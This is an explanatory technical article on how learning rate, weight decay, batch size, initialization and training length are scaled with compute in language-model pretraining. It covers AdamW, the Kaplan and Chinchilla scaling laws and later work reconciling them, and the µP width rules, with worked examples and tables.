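# How learning rate, weight decay, initialization and training length change with compute in large-scale training

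## Background: what grows with compute and which settings must follow

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Before pretraining starts, they must choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far each update moves the model's weights and how much text goes into each update. The best values depend on the size of the run, so a setting that worked well on a small model may work badly on a large one. The problem returns with every generation of models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

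### A pretraining run in numbers

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and N is how many there are. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and D is the number of tokens in the whole run. The model processes them in batches of B tokens. For each token in a batch, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 2.1 to about 12%. Researchers usually report the test loss, measured on text kept out of training.

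After each batch, the optimizer changes all the weights slightly in a direction that should lower the loss. Each such update is a step, and a run of S steps on batches of B tokens uses D = B × S tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) mostly trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens per run.

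Compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations in the run. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

and it comes from a simple count. In the forward pass, which produces the predictions, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a sum, so it does about 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how the loss would respond to a change in each weight, costs about twice as much. That gives 6N per token. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table that turns tokens into vectors, and also a part of the attention cost that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which is small for wide models. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only some of the weights, N has to mean the active parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses that convention.

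### One step of AdamW

Most of the studies on this subject use the optimizer AdamW. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed the original method, and Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, changed its treatment of weight decay. Take a single weight θ, and let g be its gradient, the slope of the loss on the current batch with respect to that weight. One step is then

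m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

v ← β₂·v + (1 − β₂)·g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)·θ − η·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how many past steps the averages cover. With Kingma and Ba's defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v roughly the last 1,000. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. To correct for this, m̂ is m divided by 1 − β₁ᵗ at step t, and v̂ is v divided by 1 − β₂ᵗ.

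The update divides m̂ by √v̂. If every gradient became a hundred times larger, both would grow a hundredfold and the update would stay the same. The learning rate η is therefore roughly the furthest a weight can move in one step, whatever the scale of the gradients. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by about η each step, and one whose gradients keep flipping sign moves much less. The small constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default) prevents division by zero and has little effect until the gradients are about as small as ε.

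At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01%, and a little more than a third of an update remains after 10,000 steps. One can therefore treat the weights as an average over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) updates. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) expresses that window as a fraction of the whole run and calls it the AdamW timescale. Before AdamW, common software added a penalty on large weights to the loss. Adam then divided the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrank less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW applies the decay separately from the gradient, so all weights shrink at the same rate.

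Published values of λ can't always be compared directly, because PyTorch, the library most researchers use, multiplies λ by the learning rate η, while Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula does not. A λ of 0.1 in PyTorch at η = 0.001 equals 0.0001 in the original form. The two forms also scale differently. When the batch size doubles, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, derive a λ that is √2 times larger in the PyTorch form and twice as large in the original.

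The weights start as random numbers, and the initialization scale is their variance. A unit in a layer of width n adds up n weighted inputs, so with weights of variance 1 the sum would grow with the width. The usual variance of 1/n keeps the sum at about the same size in narrow and wide networks. The schedule sets how the learning rate changes during the run. The rate normally climbs from near zero during a warmup, while m and v still average only a few gradients, and then decays so that the weights can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps followed by a cosine decay to zero, and Bergsma and colleagues used a warmup over the first 10% of the run followed by a linear decay. When a paper gives a single learning rate, it is normally the peak.

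### The loss law, and the settings missing from it

The formula that most people now use to predict the loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the study that produced the model Chinchilla. They fitted it to more than 400 runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. B here is not the batch size, which is also written B in the literature.

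Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, quotes a more careful refit of the Chinchilla runs, with E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the law predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or about 2.53. The size and data terms are almost equal, which is typical near the compute-optimal split, the division of a fixed C between N and D that gives the lowest loss. The usual rule puts this split at about 20 tokens per parameter.

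The formula does not include learning rate, weight decay or batch size. It gives one loss for each pair of N and D, although a real run with that N and D can end almost anywhere above the best achievable loss, depending on its settings. The law is therefore best read as describing well-tuned runs. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) makes this explicit by fitting only the lowest-loss configuration for each pair. Hoffmann and colleagues did not tune each run this way. They took settings such as the learning rate and batch size from existing work and rules of thumb, so their constants describe runs that are only as well tuned as those settings.

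Forecasters extrapolate such curves a long way. Epoch AI has used them to bound the compute needed for AI that would transform science and the economy. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fitted a curve to small runs and three early checkpoints, and predicted the final loss of Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2 to within 0.3%, across a gap of about 130 times in compute. If the small runs had poor settings, the curve has the wrong slope, and the error grows the further the curve is extrapolated.

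### A hundredfold scale-up

Suppose a team has tuned that run of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens and now wants to train 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Tokens per parameter stay at 20. Compute rises a hundredfold, from 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to 1.2 × 10²². Both figures are very close to Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for compute-optimal models of these sizes. The refitted law predicts that the loss falls from 2.53 to 2.13.

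The number of steps depends on the team's choice of batch size, which the arithmetic for C does not determine. The table assumes that the small run used 500,000 tokens per step, a 3,000-step warmup, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and that the team copies everything except the batch size.

| Run | Tokens per step | Steps | Warmup, share of run | Averaging window 1/(ηλ), share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
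| 1B parameters, 20B tokens | 0.5 million | 40,000 | 7.5% | 25% |
| 10B parameters, 200B tokens, same batch | 0.5 million | 400,000 | 0.75% | 2.5% |
| 10B parameters, 200B tokens, batch 3.2× | 1.6 million | 125,000 | 2.4% | 8% |
| 10B parameters, 200B tokens, batch 10× | 5 million | 40,000 | 7.5% | 25% |

Training on ten times as many tokens at the same batch size takes ten times as many steps. Each weight can still move by about the learning rate η per step, so it can move up to ten times as far over the whole run, and the optimizer applies weight decay ten times as many times. The same settings therefore amount to a different training procedure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues lengthened runs at a constant batch size and found that the best learning rate for the shorter runs was not the best for the longer ones.

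Making the batch ten times larger restores the step count, and the last row of the table looks just like the first. But each gradient now averages over ten times as many tokens, so its random error is about 3.2 times smaller (the square root of ten), and there is no reason to expect the old learning rate to still be right. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate also shifted with batch size unless they rescaled it.

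In practice, the batch has to grow because steps happen one after another and a developer can wait only so long for a run to finish. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training times. The rest had to come from more computing power per run, and a larger batch is the usual way to keep many chips busy at once.

Parameter count grows with the number of layers times the square of the width, so a model with ten times the parameters at the same depth is about 3.2 times wider. Each unit then adds up 3.2 times as many inputs, and if every weight moves by η, the sum can change by 3.2 times as much in a single step. In a small image classifier from *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten as the width went from 256 to 8,192, and the narrow network's best rate gave very bad results on the wide one or made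 training diverge.

### Why nobody tunes the largest run, and what they do instead

Trying several settings and keeping the best is practical only at small scale. A search over five learning rates, four weight decays and three batch sizes takes 60 runs, which for the 1-billion-parameter model adds up to about 60% of the compute of one 10-billion-parameter run. The same search at 10 billion parameters takes as much compute as 60 final runs. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 40,000 times as many as the 10-billion-parameter run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the training cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions of dollars. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that developers can typically train such a model only once, and Bergsma and colleagues that compute at this scale leaves "no scope" for tuning. Shorter trial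 runs don't solve the problem, since the best learning rate for a tenth of the run may not be the best for all of it.

So the settings have to come from smaller runs, and there are two strategies for carrying them up.

One approach is to fit a law for the best settings. Researchers find the best learning rate η* for several small models and run lengths, then fit a power law such as η* = c · N^(−a) · D^(−b) · B^g, where N is model size, D is token count and B is batch size. The law is linear in logarithms, so linear regression can find the exponents. The Beam team used this form in 2026 for both learning rate and weight decay. They fixed the exponents for batch size and token count beforehand and fitted the remaining four constants to sweeps on the smaller models of their series. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had earlier fitted the best batch size to compute C alone, as C^0.327 in the version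 that Bergsma and colleagues quote. In the worked example, that law makes the batch 4.5 times larger and the step count 2.2 times larger.

Fitting needs no theory of why the best settings move, but it needs a lot of runs. Schaipp notes that one team's set of sweeps took nearly a million GPU-hours. Errors in the fitted exponents also lead to larger errors in the predicted settings the further one extrapolates. If an exponent on compute is off by 0.05, the predicted setting is off by about 26% after a hundredfold extrapolation and by 58% after a ten-thousandfold one.

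The other strategy is to choose a parameterization, a set of rules tying initialization, learning rates and multipliers to the model's width and depth, under which the best settings stay constant. *Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with a toy problem in which n random numbers with mean zero are summed, the sum is multiplied by c, and c is chosen to minimize some function of the result. The spread of the sum grows in proportion to √n, so the best c shrinks as n grows, and a value tuned at n = 100 is far too large at n = 1,000,000. If c is instead written as α/√n, the best α hardly changes once n is large, so one search at a modest n works for all larger n. Maximal update parameterization, or µP, applies the same reasoning to a neural network's width. The large model is put into µP, a small version of it is tuned, and the tuned settings are copied to the large one. Using settings tuned on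 a 40-million-parameter model, *Tensor Programs V* beat the published results of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and the tuning used 7% of the compute of one full pretraining run.

Researchers disagree about how far µP lets settings transfer. The theory behind µP concerns width. *Tensor Programs V* also reports, based only on experiments, that settings transfer across batch size and training time. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that they did not transfer across either, and added separate rules for both. With those rules, they took settings from a 50-million-parameter model trained on 1.6 billion tokens and used them directly in a run with about 600 times the compute. The original µP work lists weight decay among the settings that do not transfer.

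Many teams therefore combine the strategies. Bergsma and colleagues set the learning rate with µP and fit a power law for weight decay. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) judge that many methods of either kind work reasonably well. They suspect this is because larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so a roughly right value is good enough. However, their largest model had 268 million parameters, and developers most need predictions for runs thousands of times bigger.

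## How Kaplan and Chinchilla set the learning rate and training length, and why they disagreed

Two studies supplied most of the early advice on how to use more training compute, and they disagreed. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5. With ten times the compute, a developer following the 2020 exponents would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens, while one following the 2022 exponents would increase both by a factor of 3.2. The two groups trained similar networks, and most of the gap comes from differences in how they set the learning rate, how long they trained and what they counted as compute.

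### Kaplan's single schedule

Most of the runs in the 2020 study followed the 250,000-step recipe from the previous section, regardless of model size. Each of these runs processed 131 billion tokens, or about six passes through the training set of 22 billion. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so even the largest trained on about 87 tokens per parameter.

Runs that long are suited to measuring how low a given model's loss can go. Finding the best model for a given compute budget requires shorter runs, and Kaplan and colleagues used the early parts of the long runs for this. For a budget C, they took each model's loss at step C/(6NB), where it had used up the budget, and picked the model with the lowest loss. By their fit, a compute-efficient run with a budget of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations needs at least 5,400 steps, and this minimum grows only as C^0.03, so a hundredfold increase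 in compute adds about 15%. Even twice that many steps covers only about 4% of the schedule, where a cosine decay has hardly begun. Most of the losses behind the 0.73 exponent therefore came from models still training near the peak learning rate.

If the best step count really is almost constant, the learning rate has no need to follow the length of the run, and a rule based on model size alone is enough. The study's Appendix D.6 gives such a rule, which Kaplan and colleagues used for most runs because larger models diverged at learning rates that smaller ones tolerated:

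η(N) ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 · log(N)

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If the logarithm is natural, each tenfold increase in N lowers the learning rate by 0.00032, and the rate reaches zero at N = e^(0.003239/0.0001395) ≈ e^23.2, or about 12 billion parameters. That fits the paper's warning that the formula breaks down above 10 billion parameters. In base 10, the rate would not reach zero until about 10²³ parameters.

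*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists the learning rates OpenAI chose a few months later for a series of eight models. The table compares some of them with the formula.

| Parameters | η from the formula | η in the GPT-3 series | GPT-3 batch size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 million |
| 1.3 billion | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 million |
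| 6.7 billion | 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 million |
| 13 billion | below zero | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 million |
| 175 billion | below zero | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 million |

The GPT-3 learning rates fall tenfold as the parameter count N rises 1,400-fold, so they scale roughly as N^−0.32. A power law never reaches zero, which makes it much safer to extrapolate than a formula that does. The batch size also changed along the series, so it is hard to conclude more from the comparison.

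Kaplan and colleagues also compared cosine, linear, and several faster and slower learning rate decays on a 3-million-parameter model. They concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant" as long as the learning rates summed over the run were large enough and the schedule began with a warmup and ended near zero. The differences between schedules looked like noise, but the loss varied by about 0.05 from run to run. For the 1-billion-parameter run in the previous section, lowering the loss by 0.05 takes about 50% more compute, so the test could easily have missed a useful difference.

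*What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) supports the claim within those conditions. It compared schedule families across learning rates and found that the base learning rate mattered far more than the family, although a constant rate did worse in every case.

Kaplan and colleagues noted that the best learning rate depends on the target loss, that a short run may tolerate a higher rate, and that they had not tried higher rates on runs that stopped before convergence. This last gap weakens the study because its compute-optimal points were runs of that kind. They also suspected that they had neglected some other setting, perhaps the initialization scale or the momentum.

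### Chinchilla's schedule for each run

In their first set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues trained each model size, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, at four lengths spanning a factor of 16. In each run, the learning rate fell tenfold along a cosine over the planned length. The peak rate varied only from 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the smallest models to 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ for the largest. Kaplan's 2020 formula gives about 7 × 10⁻⁴ at 70 million parameters, more than three times as high.

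The tailored decay is based on an experiment in their Appendix B. They fixed the number of training steps and set the cosine cycle to 1, 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 or 5 times that number, then repeated the comparison with a different step count. If the cycle is five times too long, training ends while the learning rate is still near its peak. Cycles up to 25% too long did little harm, but longer ones gave a clearly worse final loss. How far the rate fell mattered less, though a tenfold decay did slightly better than a decay to zero, and a fivefold decay did clearly worse.

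For each of 1,500 compute budgets, Hoffmann and colleagues picked the run with the lowest loss at that point. Every run they picked was in the last 15% of its own training, so the best model at a given budget was never one still early or midway through a longer schedule.

Chinchilla was less careful about the batch size and peak learning rate, which it took from rules of thumb, but it estimated the exponent on N in three ways. Picking the lowest loss along the training curves gave 0.50. Fixing nine compute budgets and finding the best model size for each gave 0.49. Fitting the loss formula from the previous section to all the runs gave 0.46.

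Hoffmann and colleagues then ran two direct tests. At 10²¹ operations, the best model has 4.68 billion parameters according to the Kaplan fit and 2.86 billion according to the new fit. They trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same peak learning rate, batch size and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss. The second, much larger test compared Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

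The larger test, which compared Chinchilla with Gopher, is weaker evidence about how to divide compute between model size and training tokens, because the developers also changed the optimizer. Gopher used Adam with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch that grew from 3 to 6 million tokens during training. Chinchilla used AdamW with a peak rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and a batch that grew from 1.5 to 3 million. In separate runs with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, switching only the optimizer from Adam to AdamW improved results. Some of Chinchilla's advantage may therefore come from better optimizer settings.

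### What the exponents meant for GPT-3

If the number of parameters N grows with compute C as C^a, the ratio of tokens to parameters changes as C^(1−2a). With a = 0.5 the ratio stays constant. With a = 0.73 it shrinks as C^−0.46, so using 100 times more compute divides it by about eight.

OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest got 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, got about 1.7. Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG got even fewer, about half a token per parameter, with 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model the size of the largest GPT-3 should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 12 times the compute that OpenAI used for that model.

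Training GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations. For the same compute, the Kaplan constants, interpreted as Hoffmann's group did for its test at 10²¹ operations, give an optimal model of about 310 billion parameters trained on 170 billion tokens, so GPT-3 was smaller than they recommend. Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 51 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens.

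*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the inefficiency of a poor split between parameters and training tokens as the compute spent divided by the compute a Chinchilla-proportioned run would need for the same predicted loss. With the refitted Chinchilla law from the previous section, this ratio is about 1.6 for GPT-3 and 2.9 for the split that follows from the Kaplan constants. That much wasted compute matters on expensive runs, but the loss curve is fairly flat near its optimum, and a model with more than three times the best parameter count still made reasonable use of its compute.

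### Testing the schedule explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues gave two reasons for the disagreement. They thought Kaplan's fixed 131-billion-token schedule had undervalued training on fewer tokens, because the loss partway through a long cosine is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there. They also pointed out that most of Kaplan's models were much smaller than theirs, many below 100 million parameters, and that the trend in the best model size curves slightly with scale. The schedule explanation became the popular one, but their cycle-length experiment shows only that a mismatched decay raises the loss. If it raises the loss about equally for every model size at a given budget, the best size doesn't change.

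Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by rebuilding the Kaplan setup and correcting one thing at a time. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs on two text collections, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. For each of 12 compute budgets, starting at 1.25 × 10¹⁶ operations and doubling each time, they interpolated the loss between model sizes to find the best size. They then fitted a power law to the 12 best sizes. The corrections in the table accumulate from row to row, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate after warmup.

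| Training setup | Exponent a, OpenWebText2 | Exponent a, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's batch, warmup, decay and compute count | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened to N tokens | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each budget | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Learning rate, batch size and β₂ tuned by model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

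The last layer turns the network's final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, so its weight count is the width times the vocabulary size, here 50,432. It holds 4.8 million of the 5.2 million weights that do computation in the smallest model, and about 8% in the largest. Kaplan and colleagues left it out along with the embeddings because the loss then followed one clean trend across models of different depth. But their count makes small models seem to need almost no compute. At small budgets, a tiny model then seems able to train for a very long time, so the estimated best size is too small. At large budgets the estimate barely changes, so the line of best size against compute is too steep.

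Kaplan's 3,000-step warmup, at 524,288 tokens per step, took 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only about 100 million tokens, so it would finish training with the learning rate still at a small fraction of its peak. At small budgets the best models were those small enough to get through the warmup, which again pushed the low end of the line down. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one token of warmup per parameter. On a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, any warmup between 0.25 and 8 tokens per parameter gave a loss between 3.53 and 3.55. At 16 tokens per parameter, about 80% of the run, the loss rose to 3.59.

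In a reproduction of Kaplan's setup, the best training length was at most 10 billion tokens at every compute budget. The cosine schedule was set for 131 billion tokens, so it lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5% over the first 10 billion. Hoffmann et al. were therefore right that the schedule barely decayed. But giving each run its own cosine schedule, ending at 1% of the peak learning rate, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57 and roughly doubled the compute used in the experiment.

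**Optimizer settings.** With batches of 524,288 tokens, that 5-million-parameter model takes about 200 steps, too few to train it well. Porian and colleagues swept the learning rate and batch size over 642 runs on six small models and fitted both as power laws in N. Their smallest model then used batches of about 41,000 tokens, which allowed about 2,500 steps, and a learning rate of 0.013 instead of 0.003. Smaller batches make each gradient noisier, so they also raised β₂, the constant that sets how long AdamW averages squared gradients, from 0.95 to 0.99. This lengthened the average from roughly 20 steps to 100. With these settings and no learning-rate decay, the exponent was 0.50 on RefinedWeb, and the predicted best size at Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

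Careful decay is therefore not needed to get the 0.5 exponent, but it is still needed to get a good loss. The 108-million-parameter model reached 3.44 with a cosine decay and untuned settings, but only 3.53 with a constant rate and tuned settings. Porian and colleagues found that decay helped more as compute grew, whereas shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer helped a lot at small scale (by up to 0.5 each) and little at large scale. This difference explains the table fairly well, because the warmup, batch size and learning rate settings raised the loss mainly for small models, and an error that shrinks with scale changes the slope of the fitted line.

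It also suggests why Hoffmann and colleagues could reach an exponent of 0.5 with heuristic settings. Most of their models had more than 500 million parameters, and at that size the last layer uses a relatively small share of the compute and tuning matters less. Their remark about model size was more accurate than their remark about schedules.

One weakness of the experiment is that it applies the corrections in sequence, so the effect attributed to each depends on the order. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but went back to the long warmup and left the last layer uncounted, the exponent was 0.72, so tuning lowered it by 0.12 when it came first and by about 0.07 when it came last. They also tuned every model for 20 tokens per parameter, which could bias the settings toward Chinchilla's result. To check, they estimated the loss of each run under ideal settings for its own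 length, and the exponent moved by less than 0.032, away from Kaplan's value. Their largest model, at 901 million parameters, is also small compared with the runs whose proportions developers want to predict.

### The parameter-counting explanation

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked on the same problem at the same time, mostly with algebra. They assumed Chinchilla's loss law was true and asked what exponent a researcher would find by counting parameters as Kaplan did, over the range of sizes Kaplan studied.

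The embedding table's size grows with the width, and the rest of the network grows with the depth times the width squared. If depth and width grow together, the total is

N_total = N + ω · N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. Fitted to the Chinchilla models, ω is about 47,500. The two terms are equal at about 10 million parameters. At 1 million the embeddings are over 80% of the total, and at 1 billion they are under 5%. Pearce and Song put this into the Chinchilla law and minimized the loss at fixed compute, with both parameters and compute in Kaplan's units. The best N is then no longer a power law in C. With the refitted constants, its local exponent is about 0.76 for very small models, rises a little around 10 million parameters, and falls to 0.51 for large ones. A straight line through simulated training curves for 20 models, from 790 to 1.58 billion parameters, gave 0.78.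 With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, it gave 0.74.

They checked the result on five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74 from the same runs. They also varied the training procedure while counting all parameters:

| Learning rate and schedule | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model, no decay | 0.58 |
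| Best rate for each model, no decay | 0.49 |
| Best rate, one cosine run per model | 0.46 |
| Best rate, six cosine runs of different lengths per model | 0.49 |

Moving from Kaplan's single cosine schedule to Chinchilla's several schedules slightly raised the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, whereas Hoffmann's explanation predicts that it should fall. The change that mattered was choosing the learning rate separately for each model, which agrees with Porian and colleagues' finding about tuning.

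The two explanations seem to differ on how much of the gap comes from parameter counting. Pearce and Song attribute essentially all of it to counting, and Porian and colleagues less than half. This is partly because Pearce and Song started from Kaplan and colleagues' published exponent of 0.73, and Porian and colleagues from the raw measurement of 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered 0.88 to 0.73 by using a theory of the critical batch size to correct for oversized batches. That correction had about the same effect as tuning did in Porian and colleagues' experiments, where tuned runs with Kaplan's warmup and parameter count gave 0.72. Pearce and Song therefore had no tuning error left to explain. They did not examine warmup, and their simulated exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 leave nothing for it to explain. Porian and colleagues' experiments are the better guide on this point because they changed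 the warmup directly and used about a thousand times the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, also credits the three-factor account with reconciling the two laws.

The studies also appeared to disagree about how fast the loss falls with compute C, but much of the difference comes from how they defined the loss being fitted. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, which fell as C^−0.057. The Chinchilla law subtracts E, the loss that no model can remove, and the remainder falls as C^−0.155 to C^−0.178, depending on the constants. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to losses simulated from the Chinchilla law, again leaving out the embeddings and using only small models, they got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069.

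### Where the exponent stands now

The repaired Kaplan experiments and the Chinchilla runs both give about 0.5, and both assume that the best size follows a power law in compute. The Chinchilla formula makes a further assumption. It adds a size term and a data term, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two grids of runs and found that extra data helps larger models more. They propose

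L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which is the Chinchilla law when k = 1. Kaplan's own formula for N and D raised a similar sum to a power, so the new law brings back a feature that Chinchilla had dropped. On their own grid, both laws predicted three runs of 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters from smaller ones. The Chinchilla form was off by 5.2% on average and the coupled form by 0.7%. On the other grid the two were about equally good at the furthest extrapolation, 2.5% against 2.3%, though the coupled form did better closer in.

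The coupled law gives the same formula for the best split but different fitted constants, and small differences in exponents have a large effect over a long extrapolation. At the compute of frontier models, the best tokens-per-parameter ratios under the two laws differ by a factor of 100, and Videau and colleagues report that the coupled law follows the measured ratios more closely. They set the learning rate and batch size of every run on their own grid using a fitted rule based on its N and D, so a Kaplan-style tuning error is a less likely cause of the difference.

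## Initialization and learning rate as the model gets wider and deeper

Kaplan and colleagues' formula sets the learning rate from the parameter count alone. But a model can gain parameters by getting wider (more numbers representing each token) or deeper (more layers), and each needs a different correction. The right correction also differs between parts of the network, so a learning rate that suits some weights can be badly wrong for others.

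Almost all large language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has an embedding vector of n numbers, where n is the width. The vector passes through L layers (in this section L is the depth, not the loss). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. After the L layers, the output layer scores the possible next tokens.

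The standard parameterization, the default in common software, initializes the hidden weights (those inside the blocks) with variance 1/n and uses one learning rate for all parameters.

### Why a wider layer needs a smaller learning rate

A hidden unit computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ from inputs of size about 1. With the usual initial variance of 1/n, each weight has size about 1/√n. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so y starts at about size 1 for any width n.

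Now let Adam take its first step. The gradient for weight wⱼ is δ · xⱼ, where δ is the slope of the loss with respect to y. Adam divides out the gradient's size, so each weight moves by η in the direction opposite to the sign of δ · xⱼ. The term wⱼxⱼ therefore changes by η|xⱼ|, and the direction of that change depends only on δ, which is the same for every j. All n changes point the same way and none of them cancel:

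Δy = −η · sign(δ) · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

The sum in brackets is n times the average size of an input, so the change in y grows in proportion to the width. If the inputs are roughly normal, with an average size of 0.8, a learning rate of 0.001 moves y by 0.2 at width 256 and by 1.6 at width 2,048. The change at width 2,048 is larger than y. Bringing it back to 0.2 requires a learning rate eight times smaller, 0.000125.

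Each weight in the wider layer then changes less, even relative to its own size. At width 256, a typical weight starts at 0.0625, and a step of 0.001 changes it by 1.6%. At width 2,048, it starts at 0.022, and the corrected step changes it by 0.6%. The output still changes by the same amount because eight times as many weights move together.

### The µP rules for AdamW

µP applies this reasoning to every part of the network. Its aim is that one step should change each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. For hidden weights, that means a learning rate proportional to 1/n and the usual initial variance of 1/n.

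The embedding table's learning rate should stay constant as the model gets wider. The model looks up a row of n numbers in the table for each token and does not sum over the width, so each number moves by about η per step at any width. The learning rates for biases and for the gains in normalization layers should also stay constant, because these parameters act on one number at a time.

The output layer's score for a token is a sum over the width n, s = u₁h₁ + … + uₙhₙ, where h is the final hidden vector and u is the token's output weights, so the layer's learning rate falls as 1/n. Its initial variance has to fall faster, as 1/n², because training also changes h, pushing each hⱼ in a direction that depends on the sign of uⱼ. The resulting change in s is roughly the sum of the sizes |uⱼ|. This sum grows as √n if the variance is 1/n, since each |uⱼ| is then about 1/√n, but stays constant if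 the variance is 1/n², which makes each |uⱼ| about 1/n.

µP also changes the attention score, which multiplies a query vector and a key vector of d numbers each and adds up the products. Transformers normally divide the sum by √d, which is right if the two vectors are unrelated. During training they become related and the sum grows as d, so µP divides by d.

The table works through an eightfold increase in width, with the two parameterizations matched at width 256.

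| Setting | µP rule | Width 256 | Width 2,048, standard | Width 2,048, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, embeddings | constant | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, hidden weights | 1/n | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000125 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 1/n | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000125 |
| Initial variance, hidden weights | 1/n | 1/256 | 1/2,048 | 1/2,048 |
| Initial variance, output layer | 1/n² | 1/256 | 1/2,048 | 1/16,384 |

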